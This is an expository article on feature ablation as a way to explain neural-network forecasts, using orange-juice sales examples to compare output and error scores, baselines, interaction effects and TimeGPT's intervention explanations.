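# Feature ablation as an explanation of neural network forecasts

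## Forecasting networks, input features and attribution

Feature ablation is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. An analyst removes one input or group of inputs, runs the network again and measures how much the output or the error changes. If a forecast of next week's sales falls by 40 units when the promotion calendar is removed, the calendar gets a score of 40. The word comes from biology, where ablation is the removal of part of an organism. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition to mean removing one component of a system to learn what it contributes.

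People use forecasts to order stock, roster staff and trade electricity, so they have good reason to ask which inputs a forecast depends on. In feature ablation, removing an input is simple enough, but the resulting score is harder to interpret because it can be mistaken for the answer to several different questions, when any one version of the method answers only one of them.

### What goes in and what comes out

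A time series is a quantity recorded at successive time steps. A forecasting network takes in a window of past data and predicts values for future time steps, called the forecast horizon. For example, a grocery chain might want to forecast how much orange juice one store will sell in each of the next eight weeks. The target is the number of units sold. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of forecasting networks, sorts the other inputs by when their values become available. Past covariates, such as the temperature outside the store, are known only up to the time of the forecast. Known-future covariates, such as holidays and promotions the chain has already scheduled, are also known through the horizon. Static covariates, such as the format of the store, never change. The architecture in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*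 (2019) is based on the same split and builds a separate representation for each type of input.

With $T$ for the last observed week and $H$ for the number of weeks ahead, the network is a function

$$(\hat y_{T+1},\dots,\hat y_{T+H}) = f(y_{1:T},\; x_{1:T},\; z_{1:T+H},\; s),$$

where $y$ is past sales, $x$ the past covariates, $z$ the known-future covariates and $s$ the static ones. The promotion calendar belongs to $z$, so it enters twice over: as a record of past promotions and as a plan for coming ones. "Removing the promotions" could mean deleting either part or both.

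The simplest networks return one value per step, but many recent ones return several quantiles. The 0.9 quantile for week three, for example, is the level that sales should stay below nine times in ten. Meyer and colleagues point out that staffing and energy-trading decisions depend on the cost of the worst plausible outcome, which a single expected value does not show. An explanation of a quantile forecast has to specify which quantile it covers, since a promotion can move the 0.9 quantile much more than the median.

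A feature is whatever the analyst treats as one input. It can be a whole variable or a single lag, which is the variable's value a fixed number of steps back (in weekly data, last week's sales are lag 1). This choice can greatly change the number of features. M5, a public collection of daily Walmart sales, has 30,490 series. *Chronos-2* (2025) lists a version with a 28-day horizon, eight known-future inputs and five static ones, which makes 14 variables including sales. A network with a 100-day window would receive 100 past sales figures, 8 × 128 known-future values (covering both the window and the horizon) and 5 static values, or 1,129 numbers in total. An analyst could reasonably score either the 14 variables or the 1,129 individual numbers as features.

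An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature contributed to an output. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Unlike an attribution, it is a property of the data, so an analyst can compute it without a network. Promotions and low prices correlate strongly in most shops, because a promotion usually comes with a price cut.

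### One forecast or many, output or error

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a broad survey of explanation by removal, separates local explanations from global ones. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a network forecast 140 cartons for week three, while a global explanation concerns behaviour across a whole dataset, such as whether the network makes much use of promotions.

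Analysts often get a global explanation by averaging local ones, which can hide effects that cancel out. A holiday flag might raise the forecast in December and lower it in August, so its signed average would be near zero even though it matters in both months. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, avoids this by totalling the evidence for and against each outcome separately.

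The other choice is between explaining the output and explaining the error. Suppose the network forecasts 140 cartons for a promoted week, and 100 when the analyst switches the promotion off. The promotion's output score is then 40. If the store sells 120, the forecast misses by 20 with or without the promotion, so the promotion's error score is zero. If the store had sold 105 instead, removing the promotion would have cut the error from 35 to 5, and the input would look harmful. These scores don't contradict each other, because one measures the change in the forecast and the other measures the change in its error. An output score can be computed on the day of the forecast, while an error score requires the actual sales.

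Covert and colleagues catalogue established methods for explaining either a model's prediction or its loss. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory, explains the prediction. Permutation tests, which shuffle one input across the dataset, explain the loss, as does LOCO, which refits the model without the input. Covert and colleagues use the name "feature ablation" only for LOCO, although the term is commonly used more broadly.

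### Three questions that users confuse

Stay with the orange juice, the forecast of 140 cartons and the 100 that remain when the promotion is off.

For this forecast, the trained network relies on the promotion for 40 cartons. That is a fact about the function $f$ and would hold even if the network's juice forecasts were badly wrong. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make questions about what a network relies on precise by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Here a feature is irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other inputs gives the same output as $f$ everywhere. An attribution that reports what the model does is usually called "faithful", though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists several tests of faithfulness that are not equivalent.

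*What information do the data hold about the target?* In the juice example, the question is whether the promotion calendar helps predict sales, given everything else on record. Raskutti and colleagues write irrelevance in this sense as $I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$, meaning that feature $j$ carries no further information about the target once the other features are known. If the store cuts the juice price in every promoted week and in no other, the promotion flag adds no information beyond the price. The network may still use the flag to add 40 cartons to its forecast. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), permutation can give a high score to an input that has no association with the target, if it is associated with other inputs that do. LOCO gives a nonzero score only to inputs that are associated with the target given the rest.

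The causal question is what would happen in the world if the input changed. If the chain cancelled the promotion, it would sell perhaps 30 fewer cartons. The chain likes to promote juice when it expects a hot week, so the weather accounted for part of the 40 cartons. In the notation of causal inference, a feature $X_j$ is irrelevant in this sense if $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$ is the same for every value $x$, where "do" means that someone sets the feature from outside.

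The answers can coincide, and Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which they do. Recent experiments on forecasting models show how easily they separate.

A forecasting network can fail to use information that its inputs contain. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave networks a time-shifted copy of the target as an extra input, which revealed the target's future values. On random walks, the error of Chronos-2, a widely used pretrained network, fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of a naive forecast, when it should have fallen close to zero. When they repeated the test with NVIDIA's share price, adding the future price as an input cut the error of a small linear model with 840 parameters by 62%, but that of Chronos-2 by only 6.3%. A low ablation score for that input would have correctly described Chronos-2 but been a very poor guide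 to what the input contained. Their river-flow test is weaker evidence, because although Chronos-2 gained less than the linear model from an upstream gauge, it started out more accurate and the two finished almost level.

For a retailer, the more important failure is that an ablation score can misstate an input's real effect even when the network uses the input and the input is informative. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, generated weekly store sales with known promotion and price effects, trained a neural network on them, and subtracted the forecast with nothing planned from the forecast with the plan. The difference is an ablation score for the whole plan. When the simulated merchants planned at random, the estimated lift was 1.14 times its true size. When they planned more promotions in weeks of high demand, for reasons the data did not record,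 the figure rose to between 1.33 and 1.40. The forecasts were *more* accurate in the second case, because a planned promotion now indicated high demand. LightGBM, a standard decision-tree program, also overstated the lift, by a factor of 1.26, so comparing the two models would not have exposed the error.

How much harm this overstatement does depends on the decision. Iyer found that the network's scores still identified the best weeks to promote almost perfectly. Stock orders based on the scores were off by 0.44 to 0.48 of the true lift, though they were already off by about 0.35 when planning was random. These results come from simulated shops. The scores overstated the lift in every variant of the simulation, ranging from 1.23 to 1.42 times the true value.

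A short calculation explains why. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, write log sales as $\beta \log p + \xi + \varepsilon$, where $p$ is the price, $\beta$ its true effect, $\xi$ a level of demand that the retailer anticipates but does not record, and $\varepsilon$ noise. The retailer discounts more when demand is high, so $\log p = -\delta\xi + \nu$, with $\nu$ the rest of the variation in price. A model fitted to such data learns the slope

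$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p)}.$$

If $\beta = -2$, $\delta = 0.3$, and the standard deviations of $\xi$ and $\nu$ are 0.25 and 0.1, then the variance of log price is about 0.0156, the extra term is 1.2, and the model learns a slope of −3.2. It will forecast well with that slope, because low prices did coincide with high sales. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of −3.2 more precise. In their simulations, extra data generally improved the forecasts but did not improve the predicted effect of a price change, unless prices were independent of hidden demand.

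Hong and colleagues could check only the direction of the sales response to price changes in real supermarket records. For snack crackers, Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error of the six models they tested, but it predicted lower sales after a 10% price rise in only 83% of cases. An econometric method designed for causal estimates got the direction right every time but forecast sales less accurately. Checking the direction is a weak test and provides little information about the size of the effect.

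An explanation can aim to describe a model's behaviour or the structure of the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, and shows different choices working better in credit scoring and in biological discovery. Robnik-Šikonja takes a harder line, arguing that true causal relations are nearly always hidden outside artificial examples, so only the explanation of a particular model has practical importance. Retail is a partial exception, since shops can change prices on purpose and measure sales. Without a proper experiment, though, the effect of price can still be hard to recover. Iyer tried to estimate the effect of lasting price differences from public records of a Chicago chain and got a response of −0.33 over eight weeks, but the same procedure gave −0.26 at dates when nothing had happened.

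### Early history

Explaining a network by removing parts of it predates modern deep learning. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) wanted to shrink networks and to understand them, and defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. In one test, the target depended entirely on input A, while input B had a correlation of 0.6 with the target. The connection weights followed the correlations, at 3.15 for A and 1.23 for B, and would have led a reader to conclude that B mattered. The relevance scores were 5.36 for A and almost zero for B. Because an exact score needs a full pass through the training data for every unit, they used a derivative to approximate it with less computation. With this approximation, they trimmed a seven-input network to a sufficient pair of inputs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have left such a pair 9.5%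 of the time.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko moved the idea from pruning to individual predictions in 2008 with EXPLAIN, which works on any classifier. It hides one input value by averaging the prediction over the values that the input could have taken, and reports the change in the predicted probability. Robnik-Šikonja illustrates it with a class that depends on whether an odd number of three yes/no inputs are "yes". Hiding any one of the three lowers a perfect model's predicted probability from 1 to 0.5, so each scores 0.5, and an irrelevant fourth input scores zero. Robnik-Šikonja also acknowledges that when either of two inputs would be enough alone, both can look useless because hiding one changes nothing.

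The technique became familiar through image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013, in print 2014), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel.

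None of these earlier methods was designed for forecasts. Networks have since grown from four inputs and one hidden unit in Mozer and Smolensky's test network to 102 million parameters in the smaller of the two networks that Meyer and colleagues released in 2026. The reasoning behind the methods has changed much less. Covert and colleagues traced 26 explanation methods back to the idea of removing features, and that idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. They say the methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score.

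## How an ablation score is computed

Ablation does not require access to a network's weights or gradients. Anyone who can run the network can ablate it, and the procedure for a single forecast is short:

1. Run the network on the actual inputs $x$ and keep the forecast for every step of the horizon.
2. Replace input $i$ with its baseline $b_i$, a stand-in value such as zero or the training mean, and leave the other inputs as they are.
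3. Run the network again.
4. Subtract the new forecast from the original one, step by step.
5. Put input $i$ back and go on to the next input.

### The output score

The score of input $i$ at horizon step $k$ is

$$a_{i,k} = f_k(x) - f_k(x_{-i},\, b_i), \qquad k = 1,\dots,H,$$

where $f_k$ is the forecast for $k$ steps ahead and $x_{-i}$ stands for all the inputs except $i$. This is the leave-one-out score. It has the same units as the forecast (cartons, for the orange juice) and it keeps its sign. A positive score means that the input's actual value raises the forecast above the level it would have at the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowers it. *TIMING* (2025), which explains networks that classify time series, interprets signs in the same way and takes the absolute value as the strength of the influence.

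The network forecasts all $H$ steps of the horizon in one run, so each replacement yields $H$ scores. Suppose the store plans a juice promotion for week three, and the network's forecasts with and without it are as follows.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with the promotion | 102 | 104 | 140 | 96 |
| Forecast without it | 102 | 105 | 100 | 101 |
| Score | 0 | −1 | 40 | −5 |

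The −5 in week four is plausible, since shoppers who stock up during a promotion buy less afterwards. The average over the four weeks is 8.5, which shows neither the jump nor the dip.

A network that returns quantiles has a separate row of scores for each quantile. NeuralForecast, an open-source library from the forecasting company Nixtla, does not offer ablation, but it stores the scores from its five attribution methods this way, by horizon step and output. By default it computes them only for the median, though users can also request them for the upper and lower bounds. If a network builds its forecasts from random draws, the original and ablated runs should use the same random seed, or part of the score will be noise.

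Captum, an explanation library for the neural network software PyTorch, has a standard implementation of feature ablation. According to its *Feature Ablation* page, by default it treats each number in the input as a feature and replaces it with zero. In unscaled data, that would mean a juice price of zero. The user can supply other baselines, and a mask that groups numbers to be removed together. Each number in a group then receives the whole group's score. If the analyst groups all 128 daily entries of a promotion calendar and the forecast falls by 40, the program reports 40 for each entry, so the scores add up to 5,120.

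### The error score

For the error score, the analyst compares both runs with the actual value $y_k$. The subtraction goes the other way round, so that a useful input gets a positive score:

$$e_{i,k} = \ell\big(f_k(x_{-i}, b_i),\, y_k\big) - \ell\big(f_k(x),\, y_k\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is any measure of error. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, a study of attribution for forecasting networks, use squared error. With that choice, there is a simple relation between the error score and the output score. Let $r_k = y_k - f_k(x)$ be the amount by which sales exceed the forecast. Without the input, the forecast falls short by $r_k + a_{i,k}$, so

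$$e_{i,k} = (r_k + a_{i,k})^2 - r_k^2 = a_{i,k}^2 + 2\,a_{i,k}\,r_k.$$

The first term depends only on the network, and the second depends on actual sales. For the promoted week in the table, the error score is 2,400 if sales are 150 and −1,200 if they are 105. Ordinary random variation in one week's sales can therefore make the same input look valuable or harmful.

Averaging over many weeks removes most of the effect of luck. If a network's forecast equals the expected sales given its inputs, then $r$ is unrelated to $a$, so the second term averages out to zero and the average error score approaches the average of $a^2$. The error scores of such a network give no information beyond its output scores. Real networks fall short of this ideal. If the average error score is well below the average of $a^2$, the network probably overreacts to the input, since its forecasts tend to be too high when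 the input raises them and too low when the input lowers them. A network whose forecasts are always too high or always too low can show a similar gap, so it is worth checking for that first.

There are several ways to average the change in error. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, replaces each feature with a randomly chosen value and averages the change in loss over many data points and many replacements. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) presents a network that forecasts deaths in armed conflict, and removes a feature by forcing its gate inside the network to zero. It averages the *relative* change in squared error, which is the change divided by the original error. As written, that formula gives great weight to cases that the network got nearly right. Suppose that removing a feature raises the squared error from 1 to 9 in one month and from 400 to 900 in another.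 The relative changes are 8 and 1.25, which average 4.6, but the total error rises from 401 to 909, a relative change of only 1.3. Deaths in a given place are often zero, and forecasts for quiet places can be almost exactly right, so the formula may divide by very small errors.

### Signs that cancel

Suppose the holiday flag raises some forecasts and lowers others, with output scores of +12, +8, −9 and −7 in four holiday weeks. The scores average 1, which would put the flag near the bottom of most rankings, but their absolute values average 9.

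*AtP* (2024), which traces the behaviour of language models to their internal components, includes a simple measure of the problem:

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum a\right|}{\sum |a|}.$$

It is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. For the holiday flag it is $1 - 4/36$, or 0.89. Cancellation was frequent in the language models, and *AtP* averages magnitudes because important components could otherwise be missed. Zhao and colleagues also average magnitudes when they plot how a feature's influence changes over the forecast horizon.

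Averaging absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Small random fluctuations also add up instead of cancelling, so an input that barely matters never scores quite zero. The signed and absolute averages come from the same runs, so an analyst might as well report both.

For error scores, the signed average is usually the right one. If a feature reduces the squared error by 2,400 in one week and increases it by 1,200 in another, removing it would raise the squared error by an average of 600 per week.

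### The number of runs

Explaining one forecast takes one ordinary run plus one for each input. For the 14-variable version of the M5 sales data, that means 15 runs per forecast, or 1,130 if the analyst scores each of the 1,129 numbers in a 100-day window separately. Explaining one forecast for each of the 30,490 series, variable by variable, takes 457,350 runs. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. Captum lets the user set how many ablations go into each pass.

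Among the 26 methods that Covert, Lundberg and Lee surveyed, only those that remove or add one input at a time require computation that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Many of the others need, in principle, every possible combination of inputs, which is 16,384 combinations for 14 variables. In one dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, each forecast draws on 24 hourly readings of 14 weather measurements. That makes 336 inputs, and the number of possible combinations is 102 digits long. In practice, these methods use sampling and other approximations.

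The CXPlain method reduces the computation ablation requires. It computes error scores for a set of examples in the usual way, then trains a second model to predict the scores for new examples in a single pass. For new examples, the user sees only an estimate of the ablation score.

### Three choices behind every removal method

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines each explanation method by three choices.

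The analyst must first choose how to remove inputs. Networks generally need a value for every input, so the analyst has to define a function $F(x_S)$ that makes a forecast from a subset $S$ of them. With fixed baselines $b$, $F(x_S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$, where $f$ is the original network and $\bar S$ is the set of removed inputs. $F$ must agree with $f$ when nothing is removed, and it must not depend on the removed values. Some popular techniques fail the second condition. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large objects such as mountains visible. Smoothing a temperature series would have the same fault, because the smoothed values would still differ between summer and winter.

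The analyst then chooses a function $u(S)$ that measures some behaviour of the model for every subset $S$ of inputs. It can be the forecast itself, or the negative of the error, so that better forecasts have higher values. It can also be the distance between the reduced forecast and the full one, which does not require the actual outcome. With squared error, this distance gives the $a^2$ term from the formula above.

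Finally, the analyst has to reduce all these values to one number per input. Ablation uses the difference that a single removal makes,

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

with $D$ the full set of inputs. The table shows how some established methods fit into the scheme.

| Method | How it removes an input | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets it to zero | One prediction | Removes one input |
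| CXPlain | Sets it to zero | Error of one prediction | Removes one input |
| Prediction difference analysis | Averages over plausible values, given other inputs | One prediction | Removes one input |
| Permutation test | Averages over values from the dataset | Error over the dataset | Removes one input |
| LOCO | Trains a separate model without it | Error over the dataset | Removes one input |
| Univariate predictors | Trains a model on each input alone | Error over the dataset | Adds one input to none |
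| SHAP | Averages over values from the dataset | One prediction | Shapley value |

The first five methods all produce leave-one-out scores, but they can rank the same inputs quite differently. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to create and compare more than 60 new methods. The description "we ablated the features" is therefore incomplete without the first two choices.

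Covert and colleagues also treat the inputs as players in a cooperative game, in which players share a joint payoff. In those terms, leave-one-out scores have several good properties. An input that never affects the output scores zero, and two inputs with identical effects score the same. Scores also add up across outputs, so the promotion's effect on total juice sales over the four weeks is 0 − 1 + 40 − 5 = 34 cartons. This does not extend to quantiles, because the 0.9 quantile of a total is generally not the sum of the weekly 0.9 quantiles. Leave-one-out scores lack a property called efficiency, which requires the scores of all the inputs to add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the baseline forecast.

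### A promotion on a holiday

A small example shows how the sum goes wrong. Suppose that a network has learned

$$\text{demand} = 100 + 20p + 10h + 15ph,$$

where $p$ is 1 if there is a promotion and $h$ is 1 if there is a holiday. Both baselines are 0. The last term is an interaction: a promotion sells an extra 15 units if it falls on a holiday.

With both the promotion and the holiday present, the forecast is 145. Without the promotion it is 110, so the promotion scores 35. Without the holiday it is 120, so the holiday scores 25. The scores sum to 60, but the forecast is only 45 above the baseline forecast of 100.

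The surplus of 15 arises because both scores include the interaction between the promotion and the holiday. Removing the promotion takes away its own 20 units and the 15 that depend on both inputs. Removing the holiday takes away its own 10 units and the same 15.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that this happens in general. They split a network's output into effects that belong to one input and effects $J(S)$ that need every input in a set $S$. One-at-a-time removal gives the whole of $J(S)$ to each member of the set, and it follows that

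$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(b) + \sum_{|S| \ge 2} (|S| - 1)\, J(S).$$

An interaction between three inputs counts three times, because removing any one of them removes the whole interaction. In one paper's example, a network recognises a study from the objects in a room. A book adds 3 to the output, and having a book, desk and lamp together adds another 2. The total is 5, but the ablation scores are 5 for the book, 2 for the desk and 2 for the lamp, which sum to 9.

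Deng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method, because a faithful attribution should count each effect exactly once. That seems too harsh if the question is what happens to the forecast when one input is removed. The forecast falls by 35 without the promotion, and a manager deciding whether to drop it from the plan needs that figure. The criticism is right when someone wants to divide the credit for the 45 extra units, because giving 35 to the marketing team and 25 to the calendar adds up to 60. Turning the scores into percentages, as CXPlain does with its error scores, hides the problem because the results, 58% and 42%, add up to 100%.

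Adding inputs one at a time to an empty baseline has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the interaction. The promotion alone adds 20 and the holiday alone adds 10, so the scores sum to only 30. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the interaction's 15 between the two inputs, so their scores sum to 45.

Interactions can also be negative. If promotions and holidays attract the same shoppers, the last term might be $-15ph$, and the forecast with both would be 115. Removing the promotion now lowers the forecast by 5, and removing the holiday raises it by 5. The scores sum to zero, although the two inputs together add 15 units. The holiday also appears to reduce sales, even though it would add 10 on its own.

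An analyst who does not know the formula can detect interactions between inputs with one more run, in which every input is set to its baseline. If the scores do not sum to the difference between that forecast and the original one, the inputs interact. A match is weaker evidence that they do not, because positive and negative interactions can offset each other.

### TimeGPT's intervention explanation

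Nixtla now sells this method as a feature of TimeGPT, its pretrained forecasting network. Users can request an "intervention" explanation along with a forecast. *Test forecast sensitivity*, a guide in Nixtla's documentation as of September 2026, describes what is clearly a leave-one-out score. TimeGPT replaces one input at a time with its historical average, or with its most common value if the input is categorical, then runs the forecast again and reports the difference for each day. Nixtla's *Understanding forecasts* recommends this option for exploring what a forecast is sensitive to, and SHAP for explaining a forecast that the user has already made.

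The guide's example is a shop with a year of simulated daily demand, price, promotion and temperature data. TimeGPT forecasts the next 14 days, which include a seven-day promotion. Over those seven days, the signed scores average +1.00 units for the promotion, −1.00 for the price and −0.63 for the temperature. Nixtla notes that the daily scores are often more useful than a single average, because price has a larger effect on some days than on others.

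The name "intervention" could mislead, since TimeGPT changes only a number in its own input and nothing in the world. Nixtla warns users that the real world may not respond as the model does, and that the scores are a starting point for investigation rather than causal estimates. The name CXPlain, short for "causal explanations", could mislead in the same way. Covert and colleagues note that the method is causal only in the sense that every removal method is.

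Nixtla's own example shows how much the warning matters, because all three scores have the right sign but are much too small. The guide includes the code that generates the data, so a reader can work out the true effects. A promotion adds 16 units a day. Promotions ran on 56 of the 365 past days, so the historical average of the promotion flag is 0.15, and moving from that average to a promotion adds about 13.5 units. TimeGPT's score for the promotion is 1. For the promotion week, the formulas imply effects of roughly −3.5 units for price and −1.7 for temperature.

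The forecast itself looks good, though. Nixtla reports a forecast of 92 units for the first day of the promotion, and the simulation's formulas give about 91, or 75 without the promotion. TimeGPT seems to have forecast the jump in sales while hardly using the flag that marks it. One likely reason is that the simulated promotions recur every 42 days, so the sales history alone is enough to predict the next one. If so, the score of 1 accurately measures how much this forecast depends on the flag, but a shop that took it for the effect of the promotion would underestimate that effect by a factor of more than ten.

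## What stands in for the removed input

Fixed-model ablation, which is done on an already trained network, nearly always replaces the removed input with a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change a score by a factor of several. In Nixtla's example with TimeGPT, the substitute for the promotion flag was 0.15, although a real flag is either 0 or 1.

### Five substitutes for one temperature

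Suppose a network forecasts weekly juice sales from the season and the temperature $T$ in °C, and has learned

$$\text{demand} = 60 + T + 3\max(T-20,\,0).$$

Each degree adds one carton to the forecast up to 20 °C and four cartons above that. The network receives the season as an input but doesn't use it. In its training data, a quarter of the weeks are in winter at 0 °C, half are in spring or autumn at 10 °C, and the rest are in summer, split evenly between 24 °C and 32 °C. The mean temperature is 12 °C. The network forecasts 128 cartons for a summer week at 32 °C, and the analyst wants a score for the temperature.

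The simplest substitute is zero, which gives a score of $f(x) - f(x_{-i}, 0)$, or 128 − 60 = 68. This treats zero as the absence of the input, which is right for a promotion flag but wrong for temperature, where zero means a cold week. If the same network's temperature input were in Fahrenheit, zero would mean about −18 °C and the score would be 86.

Replacing the input with its training mean $\bar x_i$ gives a score of $f(x) - f(x_{-i}, \bar x_i)$, or 128 − 72 = 56. This assumes that the mean is an ordinary, neutral value, although no week in these data was at the mean of 12 °C. The mean is still a common choice. In TempShap, Zhao and colleagues use it to replace single readings, so one hour in a run of 29, 30 and 31 °C could become 12 °C. Many networks receive standardised inputs, with the mean already subtracted, so for them zero and the training mean are the same baseline.

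Drawing the substitute at random from the $N$ training values, and averaging over the draws, gives

$$f(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x_{-i},\, x_i^{(n)}\big).$$

The average forecast over the training temperatures is 78, so the score is 50. Analysts call this marginal replacement. Every substitute is a real temperature, but the formula treats temperature as independent of the season, so three draws in four put a winter, spring or autumn temperature into a summer week. A substitute for a time series should also preserve the order of the values. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, drew 336 consecutive hourly temperatures at a time for one of their comparison methods. This kept each substitute curve smooth, but the curve could still come from the wrong time of year.

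Permutation applies the same idea to a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles the temperature column, so that each week gets the temperature of some other week $\pi(n)$, and measures the rise in average error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_{-i}^{(n)}, x_i^{(\pi(n))}),\, y^{(n)}\big) - \ell\big(f(x^{(n)}),\, y^{(n)}\big)\Big].$$

If the juice forecasts were exactly right, the mean squared error would rise from zero to 932, or a typical miss of about 31 cartons. Permutation also assumes independence.

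Conditional replacement drops that assumption. The substitutes are temperatures that are plausible given the inputs that remain:

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{-i}, X_i)\,\big|\,X_{-i}=x_{-i}\big].$$

In summer the temperature is either 24 °C or 32 °C, the average forecast is 112, and the score falls to 16. Shuffling temperatures only within each season likewise cuts the permutation score from 932 to 128. Both calculations require knowing which values are plausible, which is easy when conditioning only on the season but requires a second model when conditioning on 13 other variables over 100 days. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as the main disadvantage of the conditional approach. Any errors in the second model also affect the score.

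The temperature has therefore scored 68, 56, 50 and 16 for the same network and the same week.

### Inputs that equal their baseline

In a winter week at 0 °C, the zero baseline gives temperature a score of 0. The network does use the input, since it would forecast 68 more cartons if the week were at 32 °C. The score is 0 because the substitute equals the actual value, and the output looks the same as it would for an input that the network ignores.

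Choosing a baseline is a constant problem for calendar inputs. Hertel and colleagues note that if the baseline is a non-holiday, the holiday flag scores zero on every ordinary day. They found no sensible baseline for the day of the week, because every real sequence of weekdays is equally common and seven Mondays in a row never occur.

Random draws help only partly. With them, the winter week scores 60 − 78 = −18, which is negative because cold weather lowers the forecast. But for a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$, Chen and colleagues give the marginal score as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the input's mean, so an input at its average value still scores zero. The analyst can detect that the network uses such an input by averaging the absolute change in the forecast over the draws.

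Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that dependence on the baseline is part of the attribution task, not a defect of any one method. Even for a linear model without a constant, saying that input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ assumes a baseline of zero. In general, the contribution is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which can't be calculated without choosing a baseline value $b_i$.

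Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network takes a 10,512-pixel map of one year's temperatures and estimates how warm the globe would be that year without random variation such as El Niño. Its average error was about 0.07 °C on simulations not used in training. For one simulated map of 2022, it estimated 15.4 °C, and the researchers then explained that estimate against four baselines.

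| Baseline map | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the main attributions fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | A broad belt from 55°S to 55°N, and part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
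| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the all-zero map as the baseline, the result in effect explains why the Earth is warmer than freezing, and the tropics contribute most because they are the warmest region. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the same estimate is explained in terms of global warming, and the Himalayas become prominent. The far north still contributes little, although it has warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that its temperature varies too much from year to year to be a reliable guide.

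They used integrated gradients and a fast approximation of Shapley values, not ablation, and the two methods gave almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. They put this down to a simple network and a nearly linear task. In a linear model, a leave-one-out score also equals $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so the same reasoning applies to ablation. Comparing two attribution methods is therefore of little use unless both use the same baseline. Some methods have a built-in baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a review, warns that multiplying each input by its gradient implies a zero baseline, which for standardised climate data is the long-run average.

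A retail manager who wants to know why the forecast is higher than last week's would naturally replace the removed inputs with last week's values. For a retailer, a baseline like this is often more useful than zero or the mean.

### July dates with January temperatures

An analyst who puts a winter temperature into a summer week creates an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. The network was not trained to produce any particular forecast for such an input.

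Suppose a second juice network has learned the same formula, plus an extra term of $-2\max(20-T, 0)$ that applies only in summer. No summer week in the data was below 20 °C, so the two networks give identical forecasts for every recorded week. With random draws, the temperature in the 32 °C week scores 50 for the first network and 70 for the second. With a zero baseline, it scores 68 and 108. These differences come entirely from summer temperatures below 20 °C, which never occur in the data. Conditional replacement gives both networks a score of 16.

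Many such clashes are possible with real forecasting data. Hertel and colleagues list 30 °C in winter, sudden jumps in electricity use, and a calendar in which Friday noon follows Monday midnight.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou ran the best-known experiments on the problem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019, in print 2021). They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models to predict a weighted sum of ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ had a weight of 1, so they mattered equally, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. The experiments made $x_1$ and $x_2$ strongly correlated. As the correlation rose, permutation tended to rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other inputs of equal weight in the more flexible models.

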